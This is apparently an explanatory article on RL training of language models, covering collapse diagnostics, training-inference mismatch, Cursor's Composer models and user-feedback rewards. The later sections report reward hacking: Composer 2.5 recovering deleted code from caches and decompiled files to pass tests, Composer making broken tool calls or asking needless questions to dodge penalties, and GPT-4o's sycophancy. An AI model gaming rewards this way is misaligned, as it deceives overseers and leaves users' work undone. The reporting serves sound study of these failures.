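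Reasoning rarely repeats word for word, so counting identical paragraphs is not enough to measure repetition. Wang and colleagues instead compute how probable each piece of reasoning is after its own prompt and after every other prompt in the batch. Reasoning that fits its task is much more probable after its own prompt. After a complete collapse, the reasoning is equally probable after every prompt, so picking the prompt that makes it most probable identifies the right one only by chance, or one time in 64 in a batch of 64. The calculation uses the model and rollouts already in training. In runs without a remedy, this measure fell well before the success rate did.

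Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. Entropy's correlations with success were between −0.11 and −0.14. RAGEN-2 concludes that entropy points in the wrong direction, but correlations this close to zero suggest only that it is a poor predictor of success. The +0.39 is moderate, and part of it may be due to a remedy that raises both mutual information and success, since some of the runs differed in how strongly they applied it.

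In the paper's own Sokoban tests, too, higher mutual information didn't always go with more success. In the most successful run, which had a 45% success rate, reasoning was matched to the right prompt only 36% of the time, compared with 54% in the untreated run. In another run, the matching rate was 91%, but the agent solved only 16% of its puzzles. Mutual information is therefore useful as an early warning but can't replace testing whether the agent completes its task.

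### Keeping the tasks that carry signal

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which all the rollouts earn about the same reward. On these tasks, the reward hardly affects the update, which comes mostly from two regularizers, a penalty for diverging from a reference model and a small bonus for entropy. Both act the same way on every task. The entropy bonus encourages variety whether or not it is relevant to the puzzle, so over many updates the reasoning can drift towards text that would suit any puzzle.

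To test whether reward differences matter, the team sorted Sokoban tasks by the variance of their rewards and trained four agents, each on one quarter of the tasks. The agents solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of puzzles, in order from highest variance to lowest, and mutual information fell as well. This is good evidence that agents learn little from low-variance tasks. The evidence against the regularizers is weaker, because changing their strength shifted entropy much more than it shifted mutual information.

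The proposed remedy filters the tasks at every training step:

1. The agent makes several rollouts of each task, 16 in the standard set-up.
2. The software computes the variance of the rewards for each task.
3. It ranks the tasks from the highest variance to the lowest.
4. Starting from the top, it keeps tasks until they account for 90% of the total variance.
5. It updates the model on those tasks only.

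Suppose the eight variances are 6, 5, 2.5, 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 15, and the first three make up 90% of that, or 13.5, so the update leaves out the other five tasks. If every task had a similar variance, the same rule would keep nearly all of them. Some earlier recipes use a milder version of this filter, dropping only the groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.

The table gives each agent's highest success rate during training, in percent, without and with the filter. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by the standard deviation.

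| Agent | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| 3 billion, DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| 3 billion, Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 |

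The filter helped most in Sokoban, where agents trained without it did badly. Countdown had little room for improvement. Many of the other differences are only a point or two, which is within the noise for a test of 512 tasks. Even the size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain, because other tables in the paper list success rates of 23.6% and 38% for the filtered agent in what seem to be the same settings. The filter did shorten training steps by 26–41%, because the trainer processed fewer rollouts.

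With GRPO on FrozenLake, the filter made the agent worse. The reward variances were all similar, so the filter could not reliably separate useful tasks from useless ones and mostly discarded data. It also stopped helping when the researchers made 80% or more of the moves in FrozenLake random, because rewards then varied through luck. It does not help with tasks that an agent always fails.

Filtering can also leave too few rollouts to learn from. Verma turned on a commonly recommended setting that excludes rollouts cut off by the length limit. Many of the agent's good rollouts were long, so the setting removed most of each batch, leaving too few rollouts per task to compare. Learning stalled until Verma raised the limit.

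### When generation and training disagree

A run can also break down because of the mismatch that the 32-bit fix in the ScaleRL study reduced: the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measures the gap at each token as

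δ = log p(trainer) − log p(generator)

with identical weights and identical text. It should be zero. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the causes: the programs use different low-level routines, add numbers in a different order and may store them at different precision. Computers round as they go, so even the order of addition can change the result.

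If the generator gives a token a probability of 10% and the trainer gives it 8%, the token appears 25% more often than it would if the trainer had generated the rollouts, and the update gives it too much weight. A common correction multiplies the token's contribution by 0.08/0.10 = 0.8, with a cap on the multiplier so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. This corrects the choice of each token given the text before it, but not the generator's higher probability of producing that earlier text.

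Small gaps in token probabilities can therefore matter in long rollouts. If the generator's probabilities were 0.1% too high at each of 10,000 tokens, its probability for the whole rollout would be too high by a factor of about 22,000. If the errors were random and independent, they would mostly cancel, and the rollout's probability would typically be off by about 10%.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether the gap between training and inference is constant. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the numerical part, which stays roughly fixed, from the lag that arises when the generator still uses older weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and that cutting the learning rate (the size of each update) suppresses it. Its method cuts the rate when the average answer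 suddenly gets longer, which the study found to be a reliable early warning. Rollouts also ran to the length limit in the failed Clip-Cov run and in several collapses in the ScaleRL study. In the RAGEN-2 experiments, however, reasoning became shorter as it became repetitive, so a large change in either direction is worth investigating.

To save memory, the generator in Verma's set-up stored its cache (the intermediate results it keeps for earlier tokens) in 8-bit numbers. The average difference between the 8-bit version's token probabilities and the normal model's, measured as KL divergence, was 7.61 per token, far above Verma's limit of 0.05. On a geometric average, the 8-bit version made the tokens that the normal model would write about 2,000 times less likely. The two versions disagreed about the next token at about 40% of positions, and the 8-bit version was 3% slower. Verma concludes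 that such caches are unsafe for RL, but the gap is so large that it may reflect a fault in that set-up. Companies that only serve models report keeping about 97% of their accuracy with 8-bit caches.

Other failures in Verma's runs were unrelated to rounding. An add-on that speeds up training by merging several operations was incompatible with an objective that scores whole rollouts, and it made training unstable until Verma disabled it. In another run, the trainer and the model handled image tokens differently, so the trainer updated on misaligned text, and the model's output was broken even though the loss looked plausible.

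Agents are especially prone to this kind of error because their harness passes text back and forth at every turn. If the trainer tokenizes that text again, it may split it differently and score a token sequence that the model never wrote. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer avoids the problem. Cursor also had to guard against mismatch, on a much larger scale, when it trained its coding agent Composer 2.

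## How Cursor trained Composer 2, a coding agent in daily use

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, which developers use to fix bugs, add features or search server logs. The agent can run on models from several companies, including Cursor's own. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, and the Cursor Research Team described its training in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Most published RL experiments use small models and short tasks, but Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters and works in large codebases for paying users. Its developers therefore had to care about its speed and behavior as well as the correctness of its code.

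### Choosing a starting model

Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that many of its layers contain a large number of small networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. As a result, only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time. Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch post. After users discovered the connection, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

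The team had compared three open models on three private tests. The first, FreshBench, consists of factual programming questions that earlier Composer models had to look up. In the second, a state-tracking test, a model must reproduce the file that results from a long series of edits. For the third, the team measured how well each model predicted Cursor's own code, adding up the loss over the whole codebase. A total is fairer than a per-token average because the models split text into tokens differently.

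| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek's model did best on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi for its strong general performance and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team deliberately ignored benchmarks for coding agents at this stage because it had found that RL changes agent skills so much that a model's early scores are poor predictors of its final performance.

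### More pretraining before RL

Cursor then continued pretraining Kimi on data that was mostly code. It used most of the computing power on sequences of 32,000 tokens, extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens in a shorter phase, and finished with a little supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Loss on Cursor's codebase fell log-linearly over the run.

To test whether continued pretraining helps RL, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each on the same small dataset, and put all three through identical RL runs. Versions with lower loss before RL had higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

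That is useful evidence that RL does not erase differences in the starting model, but it comes from three versions of one model. A reward measured at a single point also can't show whether a model can reach a higher maximum, learns faster or started out better. The result may not carry over to comparisons between different models. Cursor chose Kimi even though its loss on Cursor's code was about 18% higher than DeepSeek's.

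### Training inside a copy of the product

Cursor wanted the model to train with RL under the conditions in which it would later work. Each rollout ran on its own virtual machine, with the product's tools for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the codebase and the web. Some of these tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of its server software for training. Some differences from the product were deliberate, such as stricter checks on the details of tool calls.

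Each of the company's clusters could start more than 500 virtual machines a second and manage hundreds of thousands. Cursor's software could also save a machine's memory partway through a rollout, so a crash did not have to waste hours of work.

The tasks reflected what developers ask for in the product. Later in the run, Cursor used harder tasks more often, judging difficulty partly by how many turns and thinking tokens the rollouts had used. This maintains the supply of tasks that some rollouts solve and others fail. Cursor also trains on live users' behaviour, producing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The RL described in the technical report, however, used simulated sessions.

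### Changes to the algorithm

Composer 2's algorithm resembles GRPO in that it compares several rollouts of each task, but the team removed two of GRPO's divisions.

The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two failed rollouts have the same negative advantage, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. This can bias the model toward longer failed rollouts, so Cursor dropped the division.

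The team also stopped dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Composer's reward covers more than correctness, so rollouts that all solve the task can still have slightly different rewards. If eight rollouts succeed, seven with a reward of 0.99 and one, slightly shorter, with 1.00, dividing by the standard deviation gives the shorter one an advantage of +2.65. A single success among seven failures would get the same advantage. Without the division, the shorter rollout gets 0.00875 and the single success gets 0.875, a hundred times as much.

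Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of scaling hardly mattered in their maths runs. With a pure pass-or-fail reward, a group in which every rollout passes has no differences to magnify, so there is no real conflict.

Composer 2 trained on each task only once. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no reason, but a model can't benefit from memorizing the solution to a task it won't see again. Training this way requires a very large supply of tasks. Cursor also included rollouts that hit the length limit in its updates, after small tests showed no benefit from leaving them out. Verma's search agent had stalled when excluding such rollouts removed most of its batch.

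Cursor also reduces the mismatch between the generator and the trainer by updating the generators' weights mid-rollout, as PipelineRL does. It does this because coding rollouts are long, and the update means that at least the later tokens come from a recent version of the model.

In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding difference can also make the router pick different experts in the generator and the trainer, and the two programs may then give the same token quite different probabilities. Cursor's generator records which experts it used for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. If a recorded expert is implausible according to the trainer's own scores, the trainer replaces it with its own choice. The team found that these replacements reduced the worst mismatches.

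Cursor also ran the experts in 4-bit numbers to generate text faster, and used the same format in the trainer's forward pass so that generation and training would agree. The standard version of this format uses one scaling factor for all the tokens processed together, so later tokens influenced the rounding of earlier ones, and RL training diverged. Giving each token its own scaling factor fixed this. Training also diverged, after about a hundred steps, when the conversion to 4 bits used a fast approximation of division. Cursor's run suggests that low precision can work if both programs round in the same way, although Verma had concluded that an 8-bit cache was unsafe for RL.

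The final change concerns the penalty for straying from a reference model. To apply it, the software estimates the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model from tokens that the current model sampled. Many open-source programs use the estimator k3 = (r − 1) − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's. Cursor used k1 = −log r.

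Both give the right answer on average, because they differ only by r − 1, which averages zero over the current model's choices. When the models nearly agree, k3 is less noisy. At r = 1.1, for example, k3 is 0.005 and k1 is −0.095. But suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 50% and the current model gives it 0.05%. Then r is 1,000, k1 is −6.9 and k3 is about 992. A few such tokens can dominate the estimate for a whole batch, and they become more likely as the models diverge.

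### Paying for effort

A developer waiting for a one-line fix wants it quickly, but will put up with a longer wait for a difficult change. Cursor therefore included this penalty in the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the effort in a rollout. It is a weighted sum of the tokens spent on thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. The cost of a little more effort is the curve's slope, (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula gives:

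| Effort x | Penalty C(x) | Cost of a little more effort, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

Going from 3 units of effort to 15 adds 4 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 111 adds only about 1.2. The same 12 extra units therefore increase the penalty much more on an easy task than on a long one. With this penalty, the model learned to make several tool calls at once instead of waiting for each result.

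Training also produced habits that Cursor did not want. At times the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, stopped using any tool except the terminal, or created to-do items and left them unfinished. Code can still pass its tests when the model does these things, so a reward for correctness alone would do little to prevent them. The team watched for such behaviour during the run and added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use.

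Each addition gives the model something else to exploit, so this approach relies on somebody noticing the next bad habit.

### Learning to summarize

A long rollout can outgrow the amount of text that a model is able to read at once. Many harnesses respond by asking a model for a summary or dropping the oldest text, and the agent may lose something it needs. Cursor made summarizing part of the RL task, as Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain:

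1. Composer works until its context reaches a set length.
2. The harness asks it to summarize the context.
3. Composer thinks about what to keep and writes a summary.
4. It continues from the summary and a short record of its plan and remaining tasks.

This may happen several times in one rollout. Training applies the same final reward to every token the model wrote, including those in the summaries. Summaries that preserve the necessary details appear more often in successful rollouts, so training makes them more likely.

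Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully tuned summarizing prompt, thousands of tokens long, on hard software tasks. They tested limits of 80,000 and 40,000 tokens. At both limits, the trained summaries halved the error caused by shortening the context. These summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for the baseline, and their prompt was little more than a request to summarize the conversation.

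In one test, an early version of Composer had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. It solved the task in 170 turns, at one point condensing more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000. The summary covered what the agent had built, the errors it had fixed, the lack of any picture so far, and what to try next. One success doesn't measure how well the method works, but several powerful models had failed the same problem in their official results.

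### Average and best-of-K scores

During RL, Composer 2's average score rose on a held-out set of tasks, and so did its best-of-K score, the best result from K attempts at each task. The team concluded that RL was improving the model's coverage of correct solutions, not only making it choose known solutions more often. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, suggests more directly that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

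Whether that follows depends on K. The starting models that Yue and colleagues tested overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so both sides of that dispute would predict a rising best-of-K score at a small K. Stronger evidence would be a list of tasks that only the trained model solved when both models had a few hundred attempts at each, though running that many attempts is impractical with agents.

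Cursor's interpretation could still be right. Its training run used varied tasks, moved on to harder ones and rewarded more than passing, which should help a model learn from problems it rarely solves. Some of the gain may also come from learning to use Cursor's tools. An agent that keeps misusing the file editor may fail every attempt at a bug it could otherwise fix, and RL can correct the misuse without teaching the agent anything new about programming.

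### Scores on three benchmarks

Cursor tested Composer 2 on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and on two public ones. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real software issues in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks. The scores below, in percent, come from tests in Cursor's harness, except those in parentheses, which the model's developer reported.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
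|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 beat Kimi by 25 points on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it was 8.6 points ahead of Kimi in Cursor's harness, but less than one point ahead of the score that Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of the improvement on that benchmark may therefore come from working better in Cursor's harness, which is useful to Cursor's customers but is weaker evidence of better programming ability in general. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 was still almost 11 points ahead of Moonshot's figure, so familiarity with the harness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

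### How far to trust CursorBench

CursorBench tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes a tool that traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which supplies both a task and a reference solution. The requests are often vague and short, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. The solutions are larger, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench.

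One task starts with a complaint that a program reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The agent gets the code and the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The code looks correct, but a bug in the build tool that translates it makes the program keep an old error and raise it again at the end. An agent that reads only the file named in the request will probably miss the bug.

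Cursor had good reasons to build such a test. Public benchmarks focus on fixing isolated bugs, and their solutions are often in models' training data. They can also fail to separate models of different quality. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9%, while broader tests showed a larger gap. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience in the product more closely than public benchmarks do, although Cursor also measured that experience itself.

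Cursor wrote CursorBench, runs it, grades it with its own agents and sells one of the models tested on it. The results could favour Composer even without cheating, because Cursor trained the model in the same harness and on the same kinds of request. Cursor also used CursorBench throughout development, so it may have gradually favoured changes that raised its score. The tasks come from requests whose results an engineer kept, which may leave out work that no agent could do.

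Cursor's table did put GPT-5.4 ahead of Composer 2, which suggests the company wasn't only trying to flatter its own product. CursorBench is reasonable evidence that Composer 2 improved greatly at the work Cursor wanted from it, but weaker evidence of how it compares with rivals outside Cursor's editor.

### What more RL bought

Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, shows the effect of extra RL more clearly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says Cursor built it by scaling RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. This later training used more compute than pretraining the base model, which puts Composer 1.5 beyond the point of parity in Ord's cost table. Cursor concluded that RL for coding could keep scaling with predictable gains.

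Scores in the later technical report rose by 6.2 points on CursorBench, 7.9 on Terminal-Bench and 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual with the 20-fold increase. If the gains were log-linear, each tenfold increase would add about five to seven points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Composer 1.5 also learned to summarize its own work, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the gains are modest for such a large increase, much as Ord would expect.

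Composer 2 gained another 17.1 points on CursorBench. It had a new starting model, continued pretraining and a revised RL recipe, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The gain is consistent with Cursor's finding with Qwen that the model's state before RL matters.

Cursor's later compute figures count RL and continued pretraining together. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2, The Indian Express reports. For Composer 2.5, released in May, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute. Both models started from Kimi K2.5, so if the two figures count compute in the same way, Cursor's training compute rose from about three times that of the base model to nearly six times.

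### Feedback on a single step in Composer 2.5

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with the Composer 2 recipe but added a way to correct individual mistakes, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A single reward at the end of a rollout does little to discourage one mistake, such as trying to use a tool that doesn't exist, among hundreds of sensible tool calls.

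Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the remedy. The training software goes back to the faulty turn, inserts a hint into the context, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's next-token probabilities with the hint in place. An update then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those targets, for that turn only. To illustrate with invented numbers, the model might choose the missing tool 60% of the time without the hint and 2% with it. Training pushes the 60% down towards 2%, so that the model eventually behaves as if it had read the hint.

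The usual RL update on the whole rollout continues alongside this. The hint provides a target for every token in the turn, but the target comes from the same model, so the method can only teach what the model already does when given a hint. Cursor used it for problems like bad tool calls, confusing explanations and lapses of style, which suit the method. It would not help with a bug that the model can't solve even with a hint.

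Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. In one method of creating these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase with many tests. The model being trained must then restore the feature, and the tests that cover it serve as the verifier.

Deleting code can leave traces, however, and Composer 2.5 learned to find them. In one case it worked out the format of a leftover Python cache and recovered the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing programming interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. Both methods took skill, but they would not help a customer who wanted a feature that had never existed.

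Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1 and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, whose solutions an agent may be able to find online. Its CursorBench score is only two points higher than Composer 2's, which came from an earlier version with easier problems, and Jain warns against comparing scores across versions.

### After Composer

Cursor seems to have released no Composer model since then. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor has told two congressional committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

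Cursor's training work moved to the Grok models. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, many of them showing how developers and agents work together. That data makes CursorBench results harder to interpret. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) notes that Cursor disclosed an advantage in training data alongside Grok 4.5's results, and does not treat those results as neutral evidence.

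The Grok models do not lead the benchmark, whatever advantage they may have. On version 4.1, Cursor lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon first at 65.4%, with Grok 4.7 at 48.6% and Grok 4.6 at 44.3%. Cursor gave Grok 4.7 both a larger base model and a longer RL run, weighted towards problems that take many hours, so we can't tell from its lead over Grok 4.6 how much the extra RL contributed.

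## What happened when user approval was the reward in Composer 1.5 and GPT-4o

Cursor's simulated sessions closely copy a developer's computer, but with no developer using it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor also trains on live use mainly because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 on live sessions, using people's reactions as the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI had added user ratings to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days.

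### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

A developer can prompt a language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic this is. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same customer-service agent. An index from 0 to 100 measured how closely the models resembled people in how they talked, how often the agent succeeded with them and how they rated it afterwards. The best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with one another.

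The simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tried something else instead of objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, and they rated it more generously. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks. An agent trained only with such simulated users would get little practice with vague or irritated ones.

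In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one, and then tries tricks to get more reward in the simulation.

### From a reaction to a new checkpoint

Cursor first used live feedback for Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit as they type. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

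0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training with a more elaborate reward of this kind, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The improvement was that they had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

The cycle for Composer has more steps:

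1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users who let the product choose a model for them.
2. Its software records how they respond, usually within an hour of a suggested edit, and turns billions of tokens of interactions into rewards.
3. The trainer updates the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

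The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because recorded sessions, like slow rollouts in simulated training, go out of date once the weights change. Suppose a checkpoint asks a clarifying question before 5% of its edits, and users like those questions. Training on these sessions makes the questions more common. Users may be annoyed by the time the rate reaches 30%, but the old sessions wouldn't show that, so training on them would keep raising it. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimization as a reason to keep the data fresh.

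Fresh data is still noisy. A live request normally produces only one rollout, so it can't be compared with other rollouts for the same request, and a user may be annoyed for reasons unrelated to the code. Cursor therefore needs large batches to make progress.

### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares the results. Cursor reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

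| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, and does not specify whether the percentages are relative. If they are, and 10% of replies used to draw a dissatisfied follow-up, the new rate would be about 9.7%, or three fewer per thousand replies. No individual developer would notice that difference. Cursor would need about 70,000 replies in each group to distinguish it from chance at the usual 5% level, which should be easy at its scale, so the gains are probably real.

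They are also a normal size for a mature product. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, reports that RL on user feedback increased watch time by 0.61% and time spent in the app by 0.30%.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to earn heart reactions, and one version received 9.7% more of them than the baseline. That estimate is uncertain because, although each version answered a million prompts, users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval ran from under 1% to almost 19%.

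Cursor's figures are weaker evidence that Composer became a better programmer. An edit may stay in the codebase because it is correct or because nobody has found the bug yet. Faster replies may also irritate users less even if the code is no better.

The share of edits that users keep can rise because the agent skips hard requests. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are hard, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and half of the hard ones. They then keep 82 of 100 edits. If the agent stops attempting the hard requests, users keep 72 of 80, so the rate rises from 82% to 90% even though they get ten fewer useful edits. There is no evidence that this explains the 2.28%, but Composer did learn to avoid difficult edits during live training.

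### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer's tool calls are sometimes malformed, and Cursor's software originally discarded examples with malformed calls. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for those tasks.

RL could produce this habit without any plan on the model's part, though Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate. When examples with broken calls are discarded, training neither rewards nor penalizes those calls. But each ordinary failure makes ordinary attempts at such tasks less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, some of the probability those attempts lose shifts to broken calls, and no penalty reduces it again. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

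Composer's other hack was to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wanted it to ask some questions, since an agent should check what an ambiguous request means before changing someone's code. But nothing in the reward made editing the better choice again, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply.

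Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but this does little harm because the developer just keeps typing, whereas an agent that asks an unnecessary question leaves the job undone. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. One way to do this could be a small penalty for each question. With Tab's numbers and a penalty of 0.15 per question, an edit becomes the better choice once its chance of acceptance exceeds 10%, instead of 25%.

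### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

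A small change in how two rewards are weighted can make training favour flattery, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

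OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The company also says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. Four employees said that people in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily.

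In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The sycophantic version's good result on daily return complicates that remedy, because daily return looks like a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up.

The rollback did not end the problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Users were also attached to GPT-4o. According to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but the backlash was so strong that the company gave paying subscribers access again. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, by OpenAI's own figures,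 and that outside researchers have also found later models safer.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's next well-known reward problem was much less serious. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The model was using the creatures in metaphors.

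The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4, which mentioned goblins even more often. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate per response was nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

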